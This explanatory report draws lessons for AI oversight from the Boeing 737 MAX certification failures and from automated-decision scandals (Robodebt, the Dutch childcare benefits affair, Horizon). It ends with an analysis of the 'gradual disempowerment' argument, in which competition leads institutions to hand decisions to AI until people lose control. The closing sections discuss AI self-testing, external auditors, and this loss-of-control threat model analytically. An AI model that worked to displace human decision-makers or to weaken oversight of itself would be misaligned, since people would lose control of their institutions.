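The same thing had happened to the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, worked out what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, which showed that pilots could stop MCAS if someone recognised the problem in time. The captain recorded the warnings he had seen but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't know they would need them.

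### New engines on an old airframe

In December 2010 Boeing's European rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised to use up to 15 per cent less fuel. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told staff the next month that he didn't expect to do the same with the 737. He preferred to build a new aircraft towards the end of the decade. Then the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, phoned to say he was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By August 2011 Boeing had launched the MAX, a 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new aircraft $10 billion.

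A new aircraft would have prevented these two crashes, because MCAS existed to correct a problem with the MAX. But Boeing had considered a new design and given it up for fear of losing customers, so a scenario in which Boeing built one would require changing a great deal of history. A new design wouldn't necessarily have been safe. Boeing's previous new aircraft, the 787, had two battery fires soon after it entered service, and authorities grounded it worldwide in January 2013.

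Airbus faced the same market and also put new engines on an old airframe, yet the A320neo has had no comparable crashes. Competition and reusing an old design therefore weren't enough by themselves to cause the crashes. The comparison is slightly tilted in Airbus's favor, because the A320 stands higher off the ground, which leaves more room for large engines, and Boeing was the one trying to catch up. Boeing also wasn't short of money. The House committee cites research showing that Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019.

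### Keeping pilots out of the simulator

Airlines wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of every MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

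Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective. In 2013 managers rejected an extra system for checking airspeed, partly because it might have led to more training. That June, staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". When some foreign airlines asked about simulator sessions in 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot opposed them and talked at least one airline out of it.

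Boeing could have afforded to give way. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the penalty for a Southwest aircraft was about 7 or 8 per cent of that profit. But the training might not have prevented the crashes. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will respond within four seconds.

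If a test pilot could be that slow, some airline pilots would be too, even after training. Simulator sessions would have improved a crew's chances, but with thousands of aircraft flying for decades, some crew would probably have failed eventually. Training alone would most likely have only delayed the first crash. It might have done more if the simulators had reproduced the fault, because hundreds of airline pilots would have experienced it and could have complained.

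### More power, one sensor and no mention in the manual

In March 2016 two senior managers, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Boeing didn't repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Teal was the MAX's chief project engineer, but no engineers reported to him. He later told the House committee that he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it.

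Other people at Boeing did know. In December 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016 in which MCAS worked against the pilot, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but he added that a pilot fighting the system could gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is close to what happened on both flights.

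Comparing the two sensors would have prevented both crashes. Only one sensor was wrong each time, and MCAS could have switched itself off when they disagreed. Nothing else would obviously have caused the crashes instead, since both sensors would have had to fail in the same way at once. Very little would have had to be different for Boeing to have compared the sensors. The second sensor was already on the aircraft, someone had already raised the issue, and the version of MCAS on Boeing's tanker for the US Air Force compared two sensors. Boeing made the MAX do the same after the crashes.

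Hours after the redesign was approved, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The House committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Mentioning MCAS in the manual might have saved the Lion Air flight, but the second crash suggests that it wouldn't have been a reliable remedy. By then, the FAA had reminded pilots how to deal with a stabiliser that moved by itself, and Boeing had described MCAS to airlines. Earlier disclosure could also have prevented the crashes indirectly. When Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union in November 2018, the pilots were furious that nobody had told them about MCAS. If they had learned about it in 2016, they might have demanded a safer design before the MAX carried any passengers.

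### Checking on the regulator's behalf

The FAA's authorised representatives at Boeing were Boeing employees with permission to act for the regulator. At least four of them knew about the ten-second test, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another agreed to the 2013 plan to avoid calling MCAS new. In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft. A representative accepted a plan to delay the fix for three years, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft without telling the airlines about the fault.

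In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Some still raised objections. A representative asked the 2015 question about the single sensor, and a representative raised the effect of false readings after the 2016 test flight. These concerns stayed inside Boeing. Not every failure to speak up broke the rules, since the company wasn't required to tell the FAA about the ten-second test.

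Barkett and colleagues treat the MAX as their clearest example of how independent oversight erodes. They argue that trust built over decades of successful collaboration had replaced independent checking. The evidence fits that argument, but the FAA might still have approved MCAS if its own staff had done all the work. In January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA office that oversees Boeing examined MCAS in detail for the first time. Its draft report a month later found no breach of the regulations and nothing that required correction.

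Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later said that the single sensor, the unexamined redesign and the broken alert did not seriously concern him, because the design philosophy relied on pilots to intervene. FAA managers had also overruled their specialists and sided with Boeing on other questions, including lightning protection on the 787. Ending delegation would therefore have prevented the crashes only if the FAA had also stopped treating pilots as the backup, or if its managers had been more willing to support their specialists. Delegation helps explain why so few people outside Boeing understood MCAS, but the single sensor better explains why the aircraft crashed.

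### Five months between the crashes

After the first crash, the FAA no longer depended on Boeing to notice that something was wrong. Within days it issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself. A draft had mentioned MCAS, but the FAA deleted the reference. In December 2018 its engineers estimated that, without a software fix, a fleet of 4,800 MAX aircraft would have 15.4 more fatal accidents over its life, with more than 2,900 deaths, even with the directive in force.

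The House committee puts that life at 30 years, which means a crash about every two years, whereas Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts it at 45 years, or about one every three. Either way, the result was far above 0.02, the level above which the FAA must issue at least a directive, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA had already issued one, so its rules didn't require it to ground the aircraft.

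The decision to keep flying looks less reckless over a shorter period. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, and roughly 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until then would add up to about 230 aircraft-years of service. Spreading 15.4 crashes evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 to 45 years gives one crash for every 9,000 to 14,000 aircraft-years. The chance of another crash before the fix was therefore only about 2 per cent on the FAA's figures.

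But those figures assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. By December a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS on two flights, and one of them had crashed. If the assumption had held for those crews, the chance of losing at least one flight would have been only about 2 per cent. The FAA could reply that neither crew had seen its directive. Still, if one crew in ten failed, the chance of a crash before July would rise to about 20 per cent, and if half failed, the FAA should have expected about one crash. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that this kind of analysis makes a qualitative judgement look quantitative. The 15.4 figure looks more precise than it was, and its most important error was probably to overestimate how reliably pilots would respond.

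It is also unclear whether anyone with the power to ground the MAX understood the estimate. Engineers presented it to a review board in Seattle. Bahrami said he wasn't familiar with the details, and the FAA refused to tell the House committee which senior officials had known about the estimate. In February 2019, Bahrami and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off". Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA later that year, defended the decision not to ground the aircraft. Aerospace America reports that the agency had believed its directive was sufficient.

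Other countries' regulators responded faster to the second crash than the FAA. Within two days China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several others had grounded the MAX, while the FAA said it had no basis for doing so. On 13 March Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths, and told him about a part from the wreckage which suggested MCAS could have been active. He went straight to the acting head of the FAA and said they had to ground the fleet. The FAA did so that afternoon.

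The foreign regulators needed less proof than the FAA did, which would have mattered if a third crash had been imminent. But they had also let the MAX fly after the first crash, so the comparison doesn't show that a more independent regulator would have prevented the Ethiopian crash. The FAA still bears more responsibility than they do, because it had estimated the risk and already decided that MCAS needed a new design.

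Grounding the MAX in December would have saved the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight. Keeping it grounded until MCAS compared both sensors would also have prevented that kind of crash instead of postponing it. There was a precedent, since authorities had grounded the 787 after two fires that killed nobody. This counterfactual is less secure than the one about the sensors because Bahrami was confident in pilots, and might have decided to wait for the fix even if somebody had shown him the estimate.

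### A new law and a missing set of bolts

The FAA spent 20 months reviewing and recertifying the flight-control system after the crashes. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in which of a manufacturer's employees could act for the agency, and banned managers from interfering with their work. It also required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate important controls without a pilot's command, as MCAS did.

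On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the panel to repair rivets and closed it without refitting the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing had no record of the work. The NTSB blamed the company's training and supervision of factory staff, and criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated problems of this kind.

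In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the Renton factory, also warned the general manager of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was harming quality, and said he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met, Pierson said that the military would have paused production. According to his testimony, the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing then increased production further.

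Like the loss of Columbia, this second failure makes it hard to blame the first on a few individuals. It involved different staff and a different kind of mistake, but similar pressure and another weakness in FAA oversight. This supports a structural explanation of Boeing's failures, but gives less support to the idea that competition makes such failures inevitable, because Airbus faced the same competition. Many current and former employees who spoke to the House committee blamed changes inside Boeing after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. They said these changes put finance ahead of engineering. If they are right, the cause lasted for decades, but Boeing's leaders created it and could have changed it.

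The 2020 law was also a poor test of whether reform works. It dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs, which made the previous accident harder to repeat, but it largely left manufacturing alone. The panel came off because of how Boeing built an aircraft whose design had already been approved.

### AI developers that test themselves

Barkett and colleagues compare Boeing's role in certifying the MAX with self-testing by AI developers, which they call the default form of governance for frontier AI in 2026. The comparison understates a difference in whom the employees represent. Boeing's representatives exercised a power that belonged to the FAA, which could take it back, and which grounded the whole American fleet within hours of deciding to. Employees who test a model at an AI company generally don't act on behalf of anyone outside it.

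Aviation also had clearer standards. FAA guidance gave pilots four seconds to respond, so an outsider who learned of the ten-second test would have known that something was wrong, whereas AI developers and their critics often disagree about what a test result means. Flying is normally so safe that two crashes in a fleet of fewer than 400 aircraft were an obvious warning, but nobody has a comparable record of how often to expect AI agents to fail. AI developers do have one advantage, which is that a company running a model on its own servers can release it to a few customers first and can withdraw it from every customer at once.

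Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report privately on internal use. These reports give governments more information, but their value depends on the quality of the tests behind them. Outside evaluators, including those whom companies invite inside, can run their own tests. Barkett and colleagues want such evaluators to have independent funding, the right to publish their findings, and access that doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. They suggest the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as a model.

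The history of the MAX shows why publishing safety findings may not be enough. In November 2014, more than two years before the FAA approved the MAX, the NTSB published its investigation of the 787's batteries. The NTSB found flawed assumptions in Boeing's safety assessment, inadequate FAA oversight and serious problems that both the FAA and Boeing's representatives had missed. The House committee later found many of the same faults with the MAX. The NTSB can investigate and recommend, but it can't ground an aircraft or refuse to certify one.

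An outside auditor of AI developers would therefore need somebody with the power to act on its findings. It would also need a right to see results that the company would rather withhold. Boeing recorded the ten-second test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and no rule required it to show any of them to the FAA.

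## Automated decisions in government: Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Horizon

From 1999 onwards, public bodies in Britain, the Netherlands and Australia wrongly accused thousands of people of debts or crimes because they relied on computer systems, and carried on for years after insiders had identified the problem. A crash alerted regulators to a problem with the Boeing 737 MAX, but when a government computer system wrongly finds that somebody owes money, the only sign may be a letter to that person.

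None of these failures required advanced AI. Australia's Robodebt mostly divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly earnings, Britain's Horizon was accounting software, and the Dutch benefits office used a fairly simple risk model. These systems are still the closest precedents for AI in ordinary institutions, because officials had technical control and could have switched them off on any working day, but lacked institutional control. Either the people who understood the fault had no power to act on it, or the people with that power didn't use it.

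### How Robodebt created debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the scheme that became known as Robodebt. Under Australian law, benefits depend on what a claimant earns each fortnight, but the tax office could supply only a total for the year. DHS compared that total with what the claimant had reported. If the figures didn't match, the claimant had to explain why, often with payslips several years old. If the claimant couldn't, DHS divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

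Suppose, to simplify the rules, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. Claimants can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and lose 50 cents of it for each further dollar they earn. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year, and then leaves work to study. From January she claims the benefit for 13 fortnights, earns nothing, and correctly receives $6,500.

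Her earnings for the year are $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, she would have lost $450 of each payment and received only $650 in total. The system therefore calculates that she owes $5,850, although she reported everything accurately and owes nothing.

Averaging also fails for people who claim all year. If she had earned $2,000 in every second fortnight and nothing in the others, she would again have been entitled to $6,500, but averaging would have allowed her only $1,300. Once her earnings pass $1,100 in a fortnight, her payment is already zero and can't fall further. Averaging moves the excess into fortnights when she earned nothing, where it does reduce her payment. (It can also hide real debts, since someone who earns $200 every second fortnight appears never to exceed the $100 limit.)

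The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and few claimants had them. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data on claimants with some income and found that almost none had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he quotes a student whose case was much like the example above.

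A mismatch between two sets of records is a good reason to look into a claim. Before Robodebt, staff at the Department of Human Services checked about 20,000 such cases a year and could ask employers for missing details. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, which was possible only because it had left the checking to claimants. The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023) puts the unlawful debts at more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars.

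### The legal advice and the tribunal rulings

DHS made the payments, but another department, the Department of Social Services (DSS), was responsible for the law behind them. In November 2014, before the scheme began, DSS received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, a legal magazine. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* reports that David Mason, an acting director at DSS, wrote that month that his branch wouldn't support the proposal.

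A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes later found no evidence that DSS had passed this advice to DHS at the time. SBS quotes Holmes as observing that DHS had sometimes asked about data matching and received no legal advice, while DSS had the advice and kept it. But DHS knew there was a problem. DSS officials told it throughout January and February 2015 that the law might have to change, and a DHS brief to its own minister mentioned the possibility.

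Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, also knew that DSS thought new legislation was necessary, according to a Royal Commission finding reproduced on the blog North Coast Voices. The blog also reproduces the Commission's view that the proposal prepared for Cabinet reversed the legal position without explaining why. The Commission blamed Morrison for not asking about the change.

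Morrison was one of the six people whom the Commission referred for further investigation. In March 2026, investigators found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026). They cleared Morrison and attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to the departments' shortcomings, as SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports. The two inquiries conflict less than they seem to, since a minister can be careless without being corrupt. One of the two officials was Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that he intentionally misled DSS officials while the Cabinet submission was being prepared. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation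 into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* names the other as Serena Wilson.

If Morrison had asked why the legal advice had changed, Cabinet would probably have learned that it hadn't. That would have taken only a small change in events. The government might then have asked parliament to legalise averaging, which would have made the false debts lawful instead of preventing them. But it lacked a Senate majority and would have had to defend the arithmetic in public.

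The scheme's victims could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. The tribunal began to question averaging in 2016. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, gave the first of five detailed rulings against it, according to *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, which dates from Shorten's time as a minister in the government that followed. DHS applied each ruling only to the person who had appealed and kept averaging everyone else's income.

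The tribunal didn't routinely publish rulings at this first stage. An appeal by the government would have taken a case to a second stage and made the findings public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that by not appealing, DSS was "shielded from the adverse publicity". Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at DHS, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)).

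The last good chance to stop the scheme early came in 2017, after Carney's first ruling. DSS had held its legal advice since 2014, before the scheme began, and the tribunal had now given detailed reasons for the same conclusion. An appeal would have produced a more authoritative answer, but it could also have drawn attention to that advice. Bundy's admission makes it harder to name one person who should have acted, because it shows that a ruling could reach DHS without the senior official in charge of appeals ever reading it.

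The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was also examining the scheme in early 2017. The Ombudsman's report that April didn't settle whether averaging was lawful, and the government later cited the report to defend the scheme.

After that, the departments' lawyers made it easier to continue the scheme. In September 2017, with the legality of averaging in doubt, DSS lawyers sought advice to justify it. *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes the opinion they received, which accepted averaging as a "last resort" without citing any law. In August 2018 an outside law firm told DSS in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for the final version. The government stopped only in November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had claimed from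 Deanna Amato. DHS had avoided a ruling in an earlier case by cancelling the debt before the hearing.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", in a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Many of the 57 recommendations in the commission's *Report* (2023) address specific ways in which information had failed to reach anyone who would act on it. The *Report* recommends that legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation accompany the proposal to Cabinet, that departments finish draft advice within three months or record why they haven't, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-stage rulings.

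The Commission also wanted the government to consider a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions, but it didn't recommend giving that body the power to stop a system. The body might therefore have been in much the same position as the American accident investigators who criticised Boeing before the MAX flew.

### The Dutch benefits office and the rule of all or nothing

Dutch parents can receive a benefit that covers most of the cost of childcare. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance and checks claims later. From 2013 the office scored applications with a risk model trained on past cases, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found that the staff received no explanation for a high score. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the office had unlawfully used applicants' nationality, including as an indicator in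 the model.

A high score led only to a check, but the way the office recovered money could make that check ruinous. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €11,000 and the parents owe €1,000, but they have proof of paying only €800. A proportionate rule would reclaim about €180 of the benefit, but the office reclaimed all €11,000. Over several years such debts could reach tens of thousands of euros, and the office refused payment plans to many parents it judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

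The model was only one cause of the childcare benefits scandal. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because it suspected the childcare agency they used, without first establishing that the families had done anything wrong. Political pressure also mattered. A widely reported fraud by Bulgarian gangs in 2013 had led ministers and parliament to demand a tougher approach, and the government expected the extra checks to pay for themselves.

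In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, told her superiors in a memo that the office had acted reprehensibly towards the 300 families and should compensate the parents. This was the office's last clear chance to correct itself, and its directors had the authority to begin doing so, but they did not answer the memo. In August 2017 the national ombudsman also recommended compensation, but he had no power to order it. The public learned of Palmen's memo only in 2020.

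The directors could tell themselves that the law was on their side, because the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, had repeatedly upheld all-or-nothing recovery. Paying the 300 families would also have invited claims from many others. These reasons help explain the decision, but they don't excuse ignoring a lawyer who had concluded that the office was in the wrong.

Acting on the memo would have helped those families more than two years earlier. It wouldn't have helped the thousands of parents outside that investigation, because the recovery rule would have stayed in place until ministers or judges changed it. The Council of State did so in October 2019, when it ruled that the office could consider what was proportionate. Parliament hadn't amended the law before then, so the judges had for years been reading the same words more strictly than they needed to.

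A Dutch parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It concluded that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised the tax authority, ministers, the courts and parliament itself. The government resigned the following month.

### Horizon's figures as proof

The Post Office began installing the Horizon accounting system in its British branches in 1999. Most branches belong to independent contractors called postmasters, who had to repay any losses their contracts made them responsible for. Horizon sometimes reported losses that didn't exist. In the first volume of its report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concludes that some employees of Fujitsu, which supplied the system, knew this before the launch. It also concludes that a number of Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew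 or should have known.

Yet the Post Office maintained what the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, calls "the fiction that its data was always accurate". From 2000 to 2013 it brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Prosecutors relied on Horizon's figures to show that money was missing, and argued that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain it.

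English law made this easier. A prosecutor who relied on a computer record once had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer was reliable unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't. A postmaster with only the branch's own records could hardly do so, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the information about Horizon's faults.

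Prosecutors often added to the pressure by charging postmasters with both theft and false accounting. According to Williams, lawyers would have advised that a theft conviction probably meant immediate imprisonment, while a guilty plea to false accounting would probably bring a suspended or community sentence. An innocent person therefore had a good reason to plead guilty, and each guilty plea made Horizon's figures look correct.

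Williams estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 avoided conviction, but those verdicts did not affect other cases. Families attribute at least 13 suicides to the scandal, and Williams considers it a real possibility that they are right. By 30 September 2026, the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

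In Scotland and Northern Ireland, separate public prosecutors brought the cases, and they relied on Horizon in the same way as the Post Office did in its own prosecutions. The Post Office's power to prosecute therefore doesn't fully explain what went wrong. An independent official provides little protection if they accept the institution's account of its own computer system.

The Post Office had its clearest late opportunity to correct its mistakes in July 2013, when Simon Clarke, a barrister advising it, warned that a Fujitsu expert had known about bugs in Horizon and failed to disclose them in evidence. It stopped prosecuting that autumn but didn't tell the people it had already convicted. It defended Horizon until 2019, when 555 claimants won their case against the Post Office in the High Court. Acting on Clarke's advice couldn't have prevented the earlier convictions, but it could have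 spared many people years of waiting to clear their names.

Williams has yet to publish his findings on which leaders knew what and why they didn't act. The final report has been delayed because he must give the people he criticises a chance to respond (Post Office Scandal, *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, 2026). The police are focusing on 15 suspects (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*). One plausible reason leaders didn't act is that admitting the fault would have called every Horizon conviction into question, but so far that is only a guess.

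### Two systems that people stopped

SyRI was a Dutch system for detecting benefit, tax and labour fraud. It combined records from many public bodies on matters such as housing, debts and employment, and flagged people for officials to investigate. The government used it in a handful of projects, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods, and refused to reveal how the risk model worked. Civil liberties groups and a large trade union took the state to court. On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside could check the system. The government didn't appeal.

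In 2020, England dropped its exam-grading algorithm a few days after the results came out. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel exams, so teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, worried that teachers would be too generous, so it used a model to predict the spread of grades at each school, based mainly on the school's past results, and assigned those grades to pupils in rank order. An outstanding pupil at a school that had never had a top grade could therefore miss out on one. Small classes mostly kept their teachers' estimates, and this tended to favour private schools.

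Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered nearly 40 per cent of the teachers' grades. After protests and pressure from the governing party's MPs, the government and Ofqual went back to the teachers' estimates on 17 August. The correction came quickly after the results, but a parliamentary committee had already warned in July that the method might be unfair.

### Why these two stopped sooner

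| System | Did those affected find out together? | Did a court rule on the whole method? | Was it cheap to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No | Not until the government conceded in 2019 | No |
| Dutch childcare benefit | No | Yes, for the parents only in 2019 | No |
| Horizon | No | Yes, in 2019 | No |
| SyRI | No | Yes, in 2020 | Yes |
| Exam grades | Yes | No | Yes, at first |

Visibility mattered most in the case of the exam grades. Hundreds of thousands of pupils got their results on the same morning, and many knew what their teachers had expected of them. But a claimant with a Robodebt letter couldn't tell whether the department had made the same mistake with anyone else. Postmasters later testified that Post Office helpline staff had told them nobody else was having trouble with Horizon.

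The pupils also had influential allies in their parents and schools, and the deadline for university places made it hard for the government to delay. Benefit claimants had much less political influence. Postmasters, however, were often respected in their communities, and members of parliament took up their cause long before 2019. Their social standing helped them to organise, but it didn't end the scandal quickly.

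Visibility can't explain the outcome of the SyRI case, because most people whose data the system used never knew about it. Organisations with money and lawyers challenged the legislation behind SyRI, so the judges had to consider the whole system. The Australian tribunal considered one person's debt at a time. British criminal courts considered one postmaster at a time, so the Post Office could lose a case without having to change anything else.

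An outside body with the power to say no isn't enough either. The Dutch Council of State had that power for years but upheld the recovery rule. Still, a court was involved when each of the other long-running systems finally lost, and all four defeats came between October 2019 and February 2020. The cases differed mainly in how much harm people had suffered before a judge considered the right question, which was fairly little for SyRI and two decades' worth for Horizon.

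The difficulty of reversing course probably deserves more attention than it usually gets. The government already had the teachers' grades and could restore them quickly, although universities then had to find extra places. Ending SyRI cost the Dutch state almost nothing. Ending Robodebt meant giving up expected savings and refunding hundreds of millions of dollars, and the refund grew the longer the system ran. An official might have stopped it in the first month with only some embarrassment, but three years later would have had to reveal an enormous liability. Institutions therefore have a reason to test a system on a few cases first and to keep the old method available.

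### A common structure, or only the cases that people investigate?

In all three scandals, the accused person had to prove the computer wrong, the institution stood to gain money from the computer's errors, and a successful challenge usually fixed only one case. The institutions did not copy each other or buy the same software, so the cases are more independent than three failures from a single vendor would be. However, at least Australia and the Netherlands shared a political climate that was suspicious of people on benefits.

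The three cases may resemble each other partly because only failures were studied. A department that finds a bad formula early and quietly fixes it doesn't face a public inquiry, so the three inquiries can't show how often automated decisions go wrong or how often people catch the problem.

Comparisons within each case are more informative. DHS had used similar tax data for years with staff checking the discrepancies, so the data did not force it to presume that claimants were in debt. The Dutch judges abandoned the all-or-nothing rule without a change in the law. In both countries, officials or judges had a workable alternative and passed it over. The Horizon prosecutions in Scotland and Northern Ireland suggest that the failure was harder to avoid, because different people in separate institutions made the same mistake when they saw the same figures.

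On this evidence, the failures were avoidable, but they got harder to stop the longer they lasted. Somebody had to decide that a mismatch counted as a debt, or that Horizon's total counted as proof. After that, the way appeals worked and the increasingly serious consequences of admitting the mistake pushed almost everyone to carry on.

A more capable AI system could make the initial mistake harder to find. The Royal Commission wanted departments to publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. That would have worked well against Robodebt, because it is easy to see that dividing annual income by 26 gives the wrong fortnightly figures for someone with an irregular income. Experts would learn much less from the published internals of a large neural network, and an official who sees only its recommendation would be in the same position as the Dutch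 staff who saw a risk score without a reason. Testing the system on cases with known answers would help more, as would a right to have a person decide the case again from the original evidence.

None of these institutions was competing to deploy its system first. DHS had no competitor in paying Australian benefits, and the Dutch tax authority had none in recovering childcare benefits. Budget targets and fear of scandal were enough to keep officials from using their authority, so removing competition wouldn't by itself restore control.

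## The argument that competition will push people out of decisions

The officials responsible for Robodebt and Horizon had the authority to stop a computer system and didn't use it. Some researchers expect people to lose that authority altogether because of competition. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this process gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper of that name. In their account, companies and governments hand over decisions to AI one at a time, each time for a good reason, until people have little influence over what their institutions do. They don't assume that an AI system seizes power or escapes from its makers.

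The argument is hard to dismiss because it would apply even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, so better model testing wouldn't answer it. Anderson, Bengio and colleagues (2026) similarly separate AI's risks to social and political institutions from the reliability of the models.

### From sensible decisions to a loss of control

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

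1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at a growing number of decisions.
2. Institutions that delegate these decisions outcompete those that don't.
3. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As they need people less, they respond to them less.
4. Each act of delegation makes sense to whoever takes it, and becomes harder to undo as people lose skills and the institution comes to rely on AI.
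5. People therefore lose control of their institutions, although nobody chose that result.

Suppose the electricity supplier has a rival that lets AI agents buy power, set prices and collect debts, and cuts customers' bills by 4 per cent. The supplier starts to lose customers. Its board can keep people in charge of those decisions and go on losing customers, or it can copy the rival. If it copies the rival, both companies end up with roughly the customers they started with, and after a few years neither employs anyone who knows how to buy power.

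Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this in the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, they expect AI to replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, AI-generated material would increasingly determine which ideas spread, and might exploit human weaknesses. The state would become an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, in which citizens have no real part. Losing influence in one area would make it harder to keep influence in the others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying, and a government that taxes those companies depends less on taxing its voters' wages. Kulveit and colleagues think the result would be global and permanent, and could plausibly end in human extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to live well.

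The argument relies heavily on the claim that institutions respond to people because they need them, and the evidence for that claim is mixed. Political scientists have long argued, similarly, that oil revenue gives a government less reason to listen to its citizens because it can fund itself without their taxes. But Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Governments also spend heavily on retired people, whom employers no longer need, because retired people vote and most voters expect to grow old. So people can keep influence over an institution that no longer needs their labour, at least for a long time, if they already have rights that others respect. Nobody knows whether those rights would last if institutions stopped needing almost everyone's labour at once.

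### How free choices can lead to the same result

The general theory behind the argument comes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he defends a version of technological determinism, a label he says scholars mostly use to dismiss other people's claims. He argues that people may be free to adopt or refuse a technology, but under economic and military competition, the societies and companies that remain influential over time are mostly those that adopted whatever made them richer or stronger.

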